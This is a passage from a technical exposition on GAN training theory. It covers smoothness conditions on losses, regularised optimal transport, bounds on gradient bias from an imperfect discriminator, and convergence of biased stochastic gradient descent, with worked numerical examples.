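D1 has an equivalent form that is easier to check. When p moves, the loss may change by at most alpha times the Wasserstein distance moved. The Wasserstein loss meets this condition with alpha = 1, by the triangle inequality. The original GAN loss does not, because the JSD jumps at theta = 0 in the parallel-segments example, and the non-saturating objective jumps to infinity there. The smooth-critic metric also fails. The 1-smooth functions include linear functions of every slope, because a linear function has no curvature. If the generated and real means differ, steeper functions give ever larger values, so the loss is infinite.

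The Wasserstein loss fails D2 when the data is at 0 and the generated samples are split equally between -1 and 1, because the optimal critic is |x|, whose slope jumps at 0. The original GAN loss can fail D2 even when both distributions have densities that are positive everywhere. For example, if the generator density is proportional to exp(-|x|/2) and the data density is proportional to exp(-|x|), then log(1 - D*) equals -log(1 + 2 exp(-|x|/2)), whose slope jumps from -1/3 to 1/3 at 0. Swapping the two densities gives a counterexample for the non-saturating loss.

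Equivalently, D3 requires that when the optimal critic for p is used to predict the loss linearly at a nearby distribution q, the error is at most (beta_2/2) times the squared Wasserstein distance between p and q. For the original GAN loss, the error includes a multiple of KL(q || p), which is infinite if q puts any probability where p has none. Even widening a uniform distribution from [0, 1] to [0, 1.001] makes this term infinite. The non-saturating loss has the same problem when q puts probability where neither p nor the real data has any. Otherwise, its prediction error is always smaller than that of the original loss, and Chu and colleagues take this as a sign that it should be stable in more situations.

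A simple example settles the open entry for the Wasserstein GAN. The data lie at -1 and 1 in equal amounts, and the generator produces a single point t close to 0. Between the data points, the optimal critic is -|x - t|. Its slope at x = 0 is 1 if t is slightly positive and -1 if t is slightly negative, so D3 fails. However, the conditions are sufficient but not necessary, and in this example Phi is constant, and therefore smooth, for t between -1 and 1.

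Only the squared MMD passes all three tests. Chu and colleagues say that its alpha grows with the square root of the data dimension d, which would force an unacceptably small learning rate. The square root is about 55 for 32 by 32 colour images, where d is 3,072. They do not prove this growth, and a direct calculation gives a better bound for the kernel they analyse, exp(-pi ||x - y||^2). The slope of this kernel never exceeds 1.52, and the slope of the optimal critic is the difference between two averages of such slopes, so alpha is at most 3.04 in any dimension.

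High dimension also causes trouble by making the critic almost flat between images. Two such images that differ by 0.1 in every pixel value are 5.5 apart, and the kernel between them is about 10^-42. Phi is therefore smooth mainly because it hardly changes. The result also assumes a fixed kernel, so it does not cover MMD GANs that learn their kernel.

### Restoring the missing conditions

The Wasserstein, smooth-critic and MMD losses each meet a condition that other losses lack, and Chu and colleagues use each of the three to repair an arbitrary loss. Their tool is the inf-convolution, which combines a loss J with a regulariser R:

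(J + R combined)(p) = the minimum over q of J(q) + R(p - q).

In one dimension, combining |x| with x^2/2 in this way gives the Huber function, which is x^2/2 between -1 and 1 and |x| - 1/2 elsewhere. Its limited slope comes from |x| and its smoothness from x^2/2, and its minimum is still at 0. For GANs, the combination amounts to adding a penalty or constraint to the discriminator's training. Under technical conditions on J, the data distribution remains the only minimiser.

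**Lipschitz constraints restore D1.** Using the Wasserstein distance as the regulariser is equivalent to limiting the critic's slope to alpha. Spectral normalisation limits the slope by dividing each layer's weight matrix by the largest factor by which it can stretch a vector. *Understanding the Effectiveness of Lipschitz-Continuity in Generative Adversarial Nets* (2018) argued that such a constraint makes the optimal discriminator's gradient reliable for a broad family of losses that includes the Wasserstein distance. *Revisiting GAN with Bayes-Optimal Discrimination* (2025) proposes a loss whose optimal discriminator may be highly non-smooth, so it restricts the discriminator to 1-Lipschitz functions. This restriction gives only D1, and a 1-Lipschitz critic can still have kinks.

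**Smooth activations restore D2.** If every layer has a weight matrix of spectral norm 1 and an activation function that is 1-Lipschitz and 1-smooth, each layer adds at most 1 to the smoothness constant, so a network of k layers is k-smooth. ReLU does not qualify because it has a kink at zero, but ELU and the sigmoid do.

*Learning from Limited and Imperfect Data* (2025) reports that smoothing the discriminator of a spectrally normalised GAN produced worse images on two datasets, and advises against it. The smoothing method was sharpness-aware minimisation, which flattens the loss as a function of the discriminator's weights. D2 is about the critic's smoothness as a function of its input, so this result does not count against smooth activations.

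Gradient penalties restore D3. Here the regulariser is the squared MMD, which becomes a penalty on the critic equal to pi/beta_2 times its squared norm in the kernel's function space. For the Gaussian kernel, this squared norm is an infinite series that starts with the integral of the squared score, then the integral of the squared slope divided by 4 pi, followed by terms in higher derivatives. Chu and colleagues keep the first two terms, which resemble the penalties practitioners already used, and leave the error from dropping the rest as an open question. Their kernel width also matters, because any other width sigma brings in a factor of (2 pi sigma^2)^(-d/2), which is about 10^-1226 for sigma = 1 and d = 3,072.

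The toy GAN's penalty, (mu/2) phi^2, is a gradient penalty because phi is the critic's slope, and it makes that GAN's beta_2 finite. So spectral normalisation and gradient penalties have different effects, although researchers developed both to limit the critic's slope. This may explain why Wasserstein GANs that used only spectral normalisation did not train well, as Takeru Miyato, one of the inventors of spectral normalisation, reported in 2018.

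Chu and colleagues tested the resulting learning rate on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs. Their generator was a list of N images whose pixels were the parameters, so A = 1/sqrt(N) and B = 0. The discriminator had seven layers and took two steps per generator step, which made the theoretical rate 1/L equal to N/(7 alpha + beta_2). They trained many models for 100,000 steps each with randomly chosen settings. The best image quality came from learning rates between 1 and 1,000 times the theoretical one. Smaller rates made too little progress, and quality deteriorated steadily as the rate grew. The theoretical rate was safe but up to a thousand times too small. The experiment did not test the difficult conditions G1 and G2, which a generator this simple avoids.

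### Smoothing the transport problem

Sanjabi and colleagues take a different route and smooth the transport problem behind the Wasserstein distance. A transport plan pi specifies how much probability travels from each generated sample G(x) to each real sample y, at a given cost per unit. They add a regulariser to the total cost:

d_lambda = the minimum over plans pi of [average cost under pi + lambda I(pi)].

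I(pi) measures how far the plan pi is from pairing x and y independently. It is either a KL divergence (entropy regularisation) or half the mean square of the ratio between pi and the independent plan (norm regularisation). Adding this term gives a single optimal plan that shifts gradually as theta changes, whereas without it the optimal plan can switch abruptly.

Their Theorem 3.1, for the entropy version, assumes that for every x and y the gradient of the cost with respect to theta has norm at most L_0 and changes by at most L_1 times the distance that theta moves. Then d_lambda is L-smooth in theta, with

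L = L_1 + L_0^2/lambda.

By the envelope theorem, the gradient of d_lambda is the average of the cost's gradient under the best plan. When theta moves, the cost's gradient changes, which contributes the L_1 term, and the plan changes too. Because I is strongly convex, the total change in the plan is at most L_0/lambda times the distance moved. Multiplying that factor by the gradient's maximum size, L_0, gives the second term, L_0^2/lambda. The constants L_0 and L_1 describe the generator and the cost together, whereas Chu and colleagues treat the two networks separately. The norm version has the same form but replaces the largest gradient with a root mean square, which is typically much smaller, so the objective is smoother for the same lambda.

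A small example shows what lambda does. The noise x is -1 or 1 with equal probability, the generator outputs theta x, the data are -1 or 1 with equal probability, and the cost is half the squared distance. The generator is perfect when theta is 1 or -1. Without regularisation, the objective is (|theta| - 1)^2/2. Its slope jumps from 1 to -1 as theta rises through 0, where the best plan swaps its pairs. With entropy regularisation, it becomes

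(theta^2 + 1)/2 - lambda log cosh(theta/lambda),

and the slope is theta - tanh(theta/lambda), which has no jump. At theta = 0, that slope changes at rate 1 - 1/lambda, which is -9 for lambda = 0.1 and -99 for lambda = 0.01. For theta between -1 and 1, the theorem gives L = 1 + 4/lambda, or 41 and 401, so it is valid but cautious.

Making lambda smaller therefore raises L, so the generator has to take shorter steps. Sanjabi and colleagues point out two other problems. The optimal discriminator moves further after each generator step, which makes it harder to track, and the discriminator must be more accurate to keep the gradient error at the same level. In their experiments, these problems grew with the complexity and scale of the task.

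A large lambda distorts the objective instead. In the example, the best theta drops from 1 to 0.96 at lambda = 0.5. Once lambda reaches 1, the only stationary point is theta = 0, where the generator outputs only zeros. Sanjabi and colleagues prove a similar collapse for linear generators. To fix this, they use the Sinkhorn loss, which subtracts the regularised cost of transporting each distribution to itself. If the cost is symmetric, a generator that matches the data exactly is then a stationary point for every lambda.

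### When the objective is only weakly convex

Weak convexity can still support a guarantee when the generator's objective Phi has kinks. Phi is l-weakly convex if adding (l/2) ||theta||^2 makes it convex. It may curve downwards, but at a rate of at most l, and any kink must point downwards, like the one in |theta|. Jin, Netrapalli and Jordan (2020), in *What is Local Optimality in Nonconvex-Nonconcave Minimax Optimization?*, note that Phi has this property whenever f is l-smooth. For each fixed phi, adding (l/2) ||theta||^2 to f gives a convex function of theta, and the maximum of these functions over phi is also convex. This holds even if the discriminator's problem is not concave or has more than one solution.

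The condition on f excludes some objectives. For example, the unregularised transport objective (|theta| - 1)^2/2 has an upward-pointing kink at 0, so it is not weakly convex for any l.

For a weakly convex example, let the data be at 1, let the generator always output theta^2, and let the critic be phi x, with phi between -1 and 1. Then f = phi (theta^2 - 1), and maximizing over phi gives Phi = |theta^2 - 1|. Adding theta^2 to Phi gives the larger of 2 theta^2 - 1 and 1, which is convex, so Phi is 2-weakly convex. At theta = 1.01 the generator is almost perfect, yet the gradient is 2.02. A small gradient norm is the wrong test here because, near the solution, only theta = 1 could pass it.

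The Moreau envelope provides a better test. For a parameter s below 1/l, it is

Phi_s(theta) = the minimum over theta' of Phi(theta') + ||theta - theta'||^2/(2s).

The Moreau envelope of Phi is its inf-convolution with the quadratic ||x||^2/(2s), and it is differentiable even where Phi has a kink. If its gradient at theta has norm eps, then theta is exactly s eps away from a point where Phi has a subgradient (a generalised slope that also exists at kinks) of norm at most eps. A small envelope gradient therefore means that theta is close to a nearly stationary point of Phi, though theta itself may not be nearly stationary.

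In the example with s = 1/4, the minimising theta' is 1 for every theta between 0.5 and 1.5, and the envelope there is 2 (theta - 1)^2. Its gradient at theta = 1.01 is 0.04, which correctly implies that theta is within 0.01 of a stationary point. The envelope's gradient is also zero at theta = 0, where Phi has a local maximum and the generator outputs 0 instead of 1, so this test is no better than the ordinary one at distinguishing good stationary points from bad ones.

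Jin and colleagues prove a guarantee for a generator that takes gradient steps against a discriminator whose gap is at most eps_D. If f is l-smooth and Lipschitz, the expected squared norm of the envelope's gradient, at a randomly chosen step out of T, is at most 4 l eps_D plus a term that shrinks like 1/sqrt(T). With l = 2 and eps_D = 0.01, 4 l eps_D is 0.08, so the norm of the envelope's gradient can settle at about 0.28, which puts theta about 0.07 from a nearly stationary point.

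This theorem needs no separate bound on the gradient bias. If g is the generator's gradient under a critic with gap eps_D, smoothness of f gives, for every theta',

Phi(theta') >= Phi(theta) - eps_D + <g, theta' - theta> - (l/2) ||theta' - theta||^2.

So g may differ greatly from the true gradient and still point towards lower values of Phi, up to an error of eps_D. This argument does not apply to the critics with reversed slopes in the previous section, because they bend ever more sharply as their gap shrinks and no single l works for all of them. The guaranteed convergence is also slower. The first term shrinks like 1/sqrt(T), so reaching accuracy eps takes a number of steps proportional to 1/eps^4, compared with 1/eps^2 for exact gradient descent on a smooth Phi.

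## Bounding the gradient bias from the discriminator's error

Gradient descent on a smooth Phi tolerates a small bias in the gradient, so the next step is to bound that bias in terms of the discriminator gap eps_D. The bias is b = g - grad Phi(theta), where g is the gradient of f(theta, phi) in theta at the phi that training has reached. The reversed Wasserstein gradient shows that such a bound needs an extra condition on how the loss depends on either phi or theta.

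### Strong concavity in phi

Suppose f is mu-strongly concave in phi. The loss then lies below a downward parabola around its maximiser phi*:

f(theta, phi) <= f(theta, phi*) - (mu/2) ||phi - phi*||^2.

The definition of strong concavity also contains a term for the slope at phi*. That term is zero at an interior maximum and never positive at the edge of a convex set of allowed parameters, so the inequality holds without it. Since f(theta, phi*) is Phi(theta), rearranging gives

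||phi - phi*|| <= sqrt(2 eps_D/mu).

Suppose also that moving phi changes the theta-gradient of f by at most l times the distance moved. By the envelope theorem, grad Phi is the theta-gradient at phi*, so

||b|| <= l ||phi - phi*|| <= l sqrt(2 eps_D/mu).

This is a bias bound with m = 0 and zeta^2 = 2 l^2 eps_D/mu.

In the toy GAN, the theta-gradient is phi itself, so l = 1, and the gap is exactly (mu/2)(phi - phi*)^2. With mu = 1 and eps_D = 0.005, the critic is 0.1 from phi*, and the size of the bias is 0.1, the same value the formula gives. So no smaller bound in terms of l, mu and eps_D can hold in general.

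The gap is usually unknown, because it contains Phi. The discriminator's own gradient, which training computes anyway, can take its place. That gradient is zero at an interior phi*, and strong concavity makes it grow at rate mu or faster with the distance from phi*. Hence

||b|| <= (l/mu) ||gradient of f in phi||.

For the toy critic from the first section, with a = 3, mu = 0.5, theta = 5 and phi = 3, the gradient in phi is 0.5. Dividing by mu gives 1, the size of the bias. If the allowed parameters form a bounded set, as with clipped weights, the gradient may not be zero at the optimum. For an f that is l-smooth in both arguments, Lin and colleagues take a gradient step of size 1/l in phi, project the result back onto the set, and use l times the distance phi has moved in place of the gradient's norm.

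Their analysis of nested training gives the bound ||b||^2 <= l eps_D, which is smaller than the strong-concavity bound of 2 l^2 eps_D/mu by a factor of 2l/mu. The smaller bound depends on how they train the discriminator. They run gradient ascent for a number of steps proportional to (l/mu) log(l D^2/eps_D), where D is the diameter of the parameter set, and this directly brings the squared distance to phi* below eps_D/l. The bound need not hold when only the discriminator's gap is known. In the toy GAN with mu = 0.01, l is about 1, and a discriminator with a gap of 0.005 can have a bias of 1, while the smaller bound would give 0.07.

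The loss is rarely strongly concave in a neural discriminator's weights, if only because reordering the hidden units produces another maximiser. The proof needs only that the loss falls below its maximum by at least (mu/2) times the squared distance to the nearest maximiser, and that Phi is differentiable, so that the envelope theorem gives the same gradient at every maximiser. The PL condition, applied to phi with constant 2 mu, implies this growth. Both the growth condition and the PL condition are hard to verify for a deep network.

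### Strong concavity in the transport plan

Sanjabi and colleagues build strong concavity into the loss, but in the transport plan instead of the network's weights. Take the norm regulariser first. The discriminator now consists of two functions, u for the generator's inputs x and v for real samples y. Its objective is

mean of u(x) - mean of v(y) - mean of V_+(x, y)^2/(2 lambda),

where V(x, y) = u(x) - v(y) - c(G(x), y), c is the transport cost, and V_+ is V where V is positive and 0 elsewhere. The last mean runs over independent pairs of x and y. Without regularisation, u(x) - v(y) could never exceed the cost. Here it can, at the price of a penalty.

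Each pair has a weight w(x, y) = V_+(x, y)/lambda, which estimates how much more often the transport plan joins x to y than independent sampling would. The generator's gradient is

g = mean over independent pairs of w(x, y) times the theta-gradient of c(G(x), y).

Theorem 4.1 states that if u and v have a gap of eps_D, the bias of g is of order sqrt(eps_D/lambda). For the norm regulariser, the proof gives the constant:

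||b|| <= l_0 sqrt(2 eps_D/lambda),

where l_0 is the root mean square, over independent pairs, of the size of the cost's theta-gradient.

The proof treats the weights w as extra variables and maximises E[u] - E[v] - (lambda/2) E[w^2], subject to w >= 0 and lambda w >= V. For any u and v, the best w is V_+/lambda, which restores the original objective. The new objective is linear in u and v and lambda-strongly concave in w, and the constraints define a convex set. The parabola argument therefore applies to w alone and gives E[(w - w*)^2] <= 2 eps_D/lambda, where w* denotes the optimal weights. The bias is the mean of (w - w*) times the cost's gradient, so by the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality its size is at most sqrt(2 eps_D/lambda) times the root mean square of the cost's gradient.

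The functions u and v may be far from a particular optimum, because adding the same number to both changes neither the loss nor g. Only errors in the weights matter, and the gap bounds those.

We can check the bound on the example where noise and data each equal -1 or 1, using the norm regulariser with lambda = 1 and theta = 0.5. The optimal weights are 1.5 for pairs with the same sign and 0.5 for pairs with opposite signs. Raising u by 0.1 everywhere raises every weight by 0.1 and creates a gap of 0.005. The resulting gradient bias is 0.05, which is below the bound of 0.11.

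The weights in this example average 1.1, but the weights of a true transport plan average 1. Sanjabi and colleagues suggest using the gap between this average and 1 to decide when to stop training the discriminator. This test can detect errors but can't rule them out, since wrong weights can also average 1.

With the entropy regulariser, the weight is w = exp(V/lambda - 1), and the objective is strongly concave in the square root of w. Converting back to w introduces the largest weight w_max, and the bound becomes

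||b|| <= 2 l_0 sqrt(w_max eps_D/lambda).

With N generated and N real samples, w_max can approach N, so 10,000 samples of each could multiply the bound by 100. The theorem's statement includes this factor only implicitly, in the phrase "order of".

Grouping the terms differently removes the factor. The difference w - w* equals (sqrt(w) - sqrt(w*)) times (sqrt(w) + sqrt(w*)). The first term in this product has a root mean square of at most s = sqrt(eps_D/lambda). The optimal weights average 1, so the second has a root mean square of at most 2 + s. If the cost's gradient always has norm at most L_0, the bias is at most L_0 s (2 + s) for any number of samples.

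Both versions measure the gap against the best functions u and v, not the best that a given network can represent, so a network that is too small has a larger eps_D but the bound still holds. Sanjabi and colleagues acknowledge that there is little theoretical guarantee that a neural network will reach a required gap, although theirs solved the problem efficiently in practice. The gap can be certified, because the regularised cost of any valid transport plan is an upper limit on Phi, and subtracting the discriminator's loss from that cost gives an upper limit on eps_D. *A Primal-Dual Smoothing Framework for Max-Structured Non-Convex Optimization* (2020) notes that many methods for solving such inner problems can produce a certificate without knowing the exact maximum.

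### Smoothness instead of concavity

A bound is also possible with no condition at all on how f depends on phi. Suppose that Phi is L-smooth, and that f is l'-smooth in theta for the particular discriminator in use. Let d be any change in theta. Since Phi(theta + d) is at least f(theta + d, phi), the inequality behind the guarantee of Jin and colleagues for weakly convex objectives holds with l' in place of l:

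Phi(theta + d) >= Phi(theta) - eps_D + <g, d> - (l'/2) ||d||^2.

The smoothness of Phi limits the same quantity to at most Phi(theta) + <grad Phi(theta), d> + (L/2) ||d||^2, so for every d

<b, d> <= eps_D + ((L + l')/2) ||d||^2.

The choice d = b/(L + l') gives the strongest conclusion. The left side becomes ||b||^2/(L + l') and the last term becomes half of that. Therefore

||b|| <= sqrt(2 (L + l') eps_D).

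The lower bound on Phi(theta + d) makes g an approximate subgradient of Phi. An exact subgradient of a convex function is the slope of a line that touches the function at theta and never rises above it. Here, the line with slope g may start eps_D below Phi, and the quadratic term lowers the bound further as d grows. Every discriminator with a small gap and a moderate l' gives such a slope, even where Phi has kinks. If Phi is smooth, the slope must be close to the gradient, because a line that starts just below Phi and tilts too far from the tangent would soon rise above Phi.

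In the toy GAN, let a = 3, mu = 1 and theta = 5, so that Phi is the parabola (theta - 3)^2/2 and phi* = 2. A critic with phi = 2.1 has a gap of 0.005. Its loss, as a function of theta, is a straight line that passes 0.005 below the parabola at theta = 5 and touches it at theta = 5.1. At theta = 5, the line has slope 2.1 and the parabola has slope 2, so the bias is 0.1. Here L = 1/mu = 1, and l' = 0 because a line has no curvature. The formula gives sqrt(2 × 0.005) = 0.1, so this bound is exact too.

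Replacing the critic's weight phi by phi^3 throughout the toy loss makes the loss no longer concave in phi, so the argument from strong concavity fails. But the set of available critics and Phi stay the same, and each critic's loss is still a straight line in theta, so the smoothness bound is unchanged and still exact.

The previous section's conditions on the two networks also bound l'. If the actual critic meets D1 and D2, then l' is at most alpha B + A^2 beta_1, with A measured as a root mean square. This bound does not include the term A^2 beta_2 from the formula for L, because the critic stays fixed while theta moves.

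The two smoothness conditions only have to hold near theta. The proof still works if d is restricted to length sqrt(2 eps_D/(L + l')), so the region where smoothness is needed shrinks as the gap does.

Optimisation theory studies such approximate gradients as inexact oracles. Devolder, Glineur and Nesterov (2011) introduced the idea in *First-order methods of smooth convex optimization with inexact oracle*. As *How to Look Inside the Black Box* (2026) defines it, a (delta, L)-oracle for a convex function F returns a value and a slope at each point. These define a line that never rises above F and falls below it by at most delta plus (L/2) times the squared distance from that point. If f is convex in theta for every discriminator, the pair f(theta, phi) and g is such an oracle for Phi, with delta = 2 eps_D and 2L in place of L. *Gradient Method With Inexact Oracle for Composite Non-Convex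 Optimization* (2017) obtains a similar conversion, with delta equal to four times the gap, for a class of objectives that contain an inner maximum. A deep generator generally makes f nonconvex in theta, which is why the bound above needs the l' term.

*Proximal gradient methods with inexact oracle of degree q for composite optimization* (2024) allows an error that grows with the step length. In its setting, if the inner solution is within distance Delta of the optimum, the error is at most a constant times Delta times the step length. This matches ||b|| <= l ||phi - phi*||, since a gradient bias b changes the predicted effect of a step d by at most ||b|| ||d||. Earlier conversions used a fixed delta proportional to the diameter of the domain, so they needed a bounded parameter set.

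### The reversed gradient under this bound

The reversed Wasserstein gradient had a bias of 2 at every gap, however small, while the smoothness bound appears to make the bias vanish with the gap. The two agree once l' enters the calculation. The critic in that example had a sharp bend, so its l' was infinite and the bound was empty. If the slope instead falls steadily from 1 to -1 over the distance 2r before the generated point, the gap is still 2r and l' = 1/r. Phi(theta) = |theta| is a straight line near 1, so L = 0 there, and the bound is

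sqrt(2 × (1/r) × 2r) = 2.

For r = 0.005, the gap is 0.01 and l' is 200. Reducing r shrinks the gap and raises l' by the same factor, so the bound stays at 2, the exact size of the bias.

A guarantee based on this bound therefore needs one value of l' that holds for every discriminator that training produces, and the Lipschitz constraint does not provide one. The regularised transport loss avoids this problem because its penalty lowers the value of a critic with badly wrong weights by a definite amount, proportional to lambda. With l_0 = 1, a bias of at most 0.1 requires a gap of 0.005 when lambda = 1 and of 0.00005 when lambda = 0.01.

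### Why accuracy costs a square root

In each bound, the bias scales with the square root of the gap, so cutting the bias tenfold requires a gap a hundred times smaller. This is because the loss is flat at its maximum. Moving phi a small distance h from phi* changes the loss in proportion to h^2 but the theta-gradient in proportion to h.

The toy GAN meets the bounds exactly, so removing the square root requires a different gradient estimate from the usual g, not a sharper proof. Ablin, Peyré and Moreau (2020), in *Super-efficiency of automatic differentiation for functions defined as a minimum*, compared three estimates for problems with an inner optimisation, and named GANs as an application. The usual estimate holds phi fixed, and its error is proportional to the distance from phi to phi*. The other two also account for how phi responds to theta, and their errors can shrink like the square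 of that distance and therefore, under strong concavity, in proportion to the gap.

The implicit estimate adds a correction to g. It multiplies the discriminator's remaining gradient by the rate at which phi* moves with theta, which it computes from second derivatives of f at the current phi. In the toy GAN, phi* moves at rate 1/mu and the remaining gradient is theta - a - mu phi, so the corrected estimate is

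phi + (theta - a - mu phi)/mu = (theta - a)/mu,

which is grad Phi exactly, for any phi. In a real GAN, the correction requires solving a linear system with one unknown per discriminator weight, and the matrix of second derivatives in phi must be invertible.

The automatic estimate differentiates through the discriminator's training steps. If each step of gradient ascent multiplies the toy critic's distance from phi* by kappa < 1, then after t steps the error is proportional to kappa^t for the usual gradient and kappa^(2t) for the automatic estimate. With kappa = 0.5 and t = 5, the errors are 1/32 and 1/1024 of the initial distance. For strongly concave problems in general, Ablin and colleagues prove a rate of t kappa^(2t). Differentiating through the steps usually takes about as much computation as the steps themselves, but it requires storing the intermediate values of phi.

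The advantage also holds when discriminator training is noisy. If the discriminator is trained with stochastic gradient steps of constant size rho, the error of the usual estimate levels off at a value proportional to sqrt(rho), while the errors of the other two level off at values proportional to rho.

The faster rates rely on the cancellation behind the envelope theorem, which requires both networks to use the same f. Ablin and colleagues show that with separate losses, as in the non-saturating GAN, the errors of the two corrected estimates are generally proportional to the discriminator's distance from its optimum again. The usual estimate does not approach the gradient of the generator's own loss under the optimal discriminator, because it ignores how that discriminator changes with theta.

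### What the batch size changes

The generator estimates g from a batch of M samples. Lin and colleagues show that if one sample's gradient has variance at most sigma^2, the average over the batch has variance at most sigma^2/M, and its expected value is g, the gradient for the current discriminator. Its expected squared distance from grad Phi is therefore at most

||b||^2 + sigma^2/M.

Suppose the bias is 0.1 and sigma^2 = 1. With 100 samples, the squared bias and the variance term sigma^2/n are both 0.01. With 10,000 samples, the variance term falls to 0.0001, but the squared bias is still 0.01.

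The expected value equals g only if the batch is independent of phi. For the losses in this section, the generator's gradient can depend on real samples as well as noise, as it does in the transport loss, so a batch used to train the discriminator does not meet this condition. Separately, noise in the discriminator's updates and overfitting to a finite set of real samples both increase eps_D.

When phi is trained with randomness, the gap varies from run to run and step to step. The squared forms of the strong-concavity and smoothness bounds are linear in the gap, so the average of ||b||^2 is at most 2 (L + l') times the average gap, or 2 l^2/mu times it under strong concavity. A few steps with a poor discriminator are therefore tolerable if the average gap is small and the constants hold throughout.

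## Applying the convergence theorem for biased stochastic gradient descent

With a bound on the gradient bias, training the generator becomes the standard optimisation problem of descending a smooth function using gradients with limited error. *On the Convergence of SGD with Biased Gradients* solves this problem with a short proof. Its main theorem assumes that Phi is L-smooth and bounded below, that the bias satisfies the (m, zeta squared) bound with m below 1, and that the sampling noise has finite variance. The theorem does not involve a discriminator, so in a GAN the discriminator's quality affects the guarantee only through m and zeta.

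### The proof

At step t the generator moves from theta_t to theta_t - gamma g_t, where gamma is the step size. The sampled gradient g_t has three parts:

g_t = grad Phi(theta_t) + b_t + n_t.

Here b_t is the gradient bias of the current discriminator. The noise n_t comes from the random batch and has mean zero and expected squared norm at most sigma^2. We write u for grad Phi(theta_t).

Because Phi is L-smooth,

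Phi(theta_{t+1}) <= Phi(theta_t) - gamma <u, g_t> + (L gamma^2/2) ||g_t||^2.

Now average over the batch. The noise disappears from the inner product and adds at most sigma^2 to the squared norm, so

E Phi(theta_{t+1}) <= Phi(theta_t) - gamma <u, u + b_t> + (L gamma^2/2) (||u + b_t||^2 + sigma^2).

If gamma is at most 1/L, then L gamma^2/2 is at most gamma/2, and we can replace the factor in front of ||u + b_t||^2 by gamma/2. Expanding the squares shows that -2 <u, u + b_t> + ||u + b_t||^2 equals ||b_t||^2 - ||u||^2. Therefore

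E Phi(theta_{t+1}) <= Phi(theta_t) - (gamma/2) ||u||^2 + (gamma/2) ||b_t||^2 + (L gamma^2/2) sigma^2.

Without noise, a step lowers Phi whenever the bias is shorter than the true gradient, whatever its direction. The bias bound replaces ||b_t||^2 by m ||u||^2 + zeta^2, which gives the modified descent lemma:

E Phi(theta_{t+1}) <= Phi(theta_t) - (gamma (1 - m)/2) ||u||^2 + (gamma/2) zeta^2 + (L gamma^2/2) sigma^2.

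The last step adds up these inequalities for t = 0 to T - 1. Every intermediate value of Phi appears once on each side and cancels, leaving only the first and the last. Their difference is at most F = Phi(theta_0) - inf Phi, the initial excess. Dividing by T gamma (1 - m)/2 gives

average of E ||grad Phi(theta_t)||^2 <= 2F/(T gamma (1 - m)) + gamma L sigma^2/(1 - m) + zeta^2/(1 - m).

The left side is the expected squared gradient norm at an iterate picked at random from the run. If the right side is at most eps^2, that iterate is eps-stationary in the root-mean-square sense.

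The theorem also covers noise that grows with the gradient. If the expected squared noise is at most M ||u + b_t||^2 + sigma^2 for some constant M, the same proof works with gamma at most 1/((M + 1) L). Separating the noise that grows with the gradient from the rest often allows a much smaller sigma^2.

The same proof also works if the bias bound holds only in total over the run, because the bias enters the proof only through a sum over steps. It is enough for the total of E ||b_t||^2 to be at most m times the total of E ||grad Phi(theta_t)||^2, plus T zeta^2. Two-time-scale GAN training needs this weaker condition because the discriminator lags behind a moving generator. Its error depends on how far the generator has moved recently, so a small current gradient does not guarantee a small current bias. *On the Convergence of SGD with Biased Gradients* notes a similar problem with delayed gradients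 in distributed training, where the known bounds depend on past gradients, and leaves that case open.

### Time, step size and discriminator quality

The three terms respond to different changes in training:

| Term | Longer training (T) | Smaller step (gamma) | Larger generator batch | Smaller zeta |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2F/(T gamma (1 - m)) | shrinks | grows | no change | no change |
| gamma L sigma^2/(1 - m) | no change | shrinks | shrinks | no change |
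| zeta^2/(1 - m) | no change | no change | no change | shrinks |

A smaller m, which also requires a better discriminator, reduces all three.

The first two terms pull gamma in opposite directions. They are equal, and their sum is smallest, at gamma = sqrt(2F/(T L sigma^2)), provided that this value is at most 1/L. The bound then becomes

(2 sqrt(2 F L sigma^2/T) + zeta^2)/(1 - m).

With F = 1, L = 10, sigma^2 = 1, m = 0 and zeta^2 = 0.01, the bias has size at most 0.1. For T = 10^5, the best step size gamma is about 0.0014 and the bound is 0.038. For T = 10^7, they fall to 0.00014 and 0.013. No T brings the bound below 0.01, which corresponds to a gradient norm of 0.1. If gamma stays at 0.0014 while T rises to 10^7, the noise term does not change and the bound is 0.024 instead of 0.013.

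Solving for T gives the number of steps that guarantees a gradient norm of eps:

T = 8 F L sigma^2/((1 - m) eps^2 - zeta^2)^2.

| Target eps | Steps with zeta = 0.1 | Steps with zeta = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 89,000 | 57,000 |
| 0.15 | 512,000 | 200,000 |
| 0.11 | 18 million | 870,000 |
| 0.1 | unreachable | 1.4 million |

Far above the error floor set by the gradient bias, a better discriminator saves few generator steps. Close to the floor, halving the bias saves about 95 per cent of the steps but requires a discriminator gap four times smaller.

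The paper's 2020 experiments show that noise can hide the error floor caused by bias. Each run minimised a quadratic function of ten variables with a fixed step size of 0.01. A constant of 0, 0.001 or 0.1 was added to each gradient, along with Gaussian noise of variance 1 in some runs. The small bias changed the level at which the run settled only when there was no noise. With noise, the term gamma L sigma^2 set that level unless the bias was large. A GAN run that has stopped improving may therefore be limited by its step size, even if its discriminator is imperfect.

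### Why the floor is real

The third term of the bound, zeta^2/(1 - m), is exact, so a better proof could not remove it. *On the Convergence of SGD with Biased Gradients* constructs a bias that points in a fixed direction and has squared length exactly m ||grad Phi||^2 + zeta^2. Descent stops where the gradient and the bias cancel. At such a point ||grad Phi||^2 = m ||grad Phi||^2 + zeta^2, so ||grad Phi||^2 = zeta^2/(1 - m).

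The rest of the bound is also nearly exact for the toy GAN whose critic always overshoots phi* by a constant e. Suppose a = 3, mu = 0.5, the step size is 1/L = 0.5, and the generator starts at theta = 5, where Phi and its gradient both equal 4. The first step moves the generator to theta = 3 - 0.5e. The gradient it receives there is zero, so it never moves again, although the true gradient is -e. The average squared true gradient over T iterates is therefore 16/T + e^2 (1 - 1/T). The theorem gives a bound of 16/T + e^2, which is too large by only e^2/T.

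No optimiser that sees only the biased gradients can guarantee a true gradient smaller than the bias. Suppose the training set has mean 3.1 and the true mean is either 3 or 3.2. A perfectly trained critic on that set gives the generator the same gradients in both cases, with a bias of size 0.2. For any theta that the optimiser returns, the two possible true gradients, (theta - 3)/0.5 and (theta - 3.2)/0.5, differ by 0.4, so at least one of them has size 0.2 or more.

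The number of steps is also close to the best possible. Shyam and Bullins (2026), in *On the Limits of Biased Derivative Information for Nonconvex Stochastic Optimization*, consider a bias of norm at most zeta and ask how many gradients a method needs before its squared gradient norm is at most eps^2 + zeta^2. They prove that in the worst case the number is at least proportional to

F L/(eps^2 + zeta^2) + F L sigma^2/(eps^4 + zeta^4),

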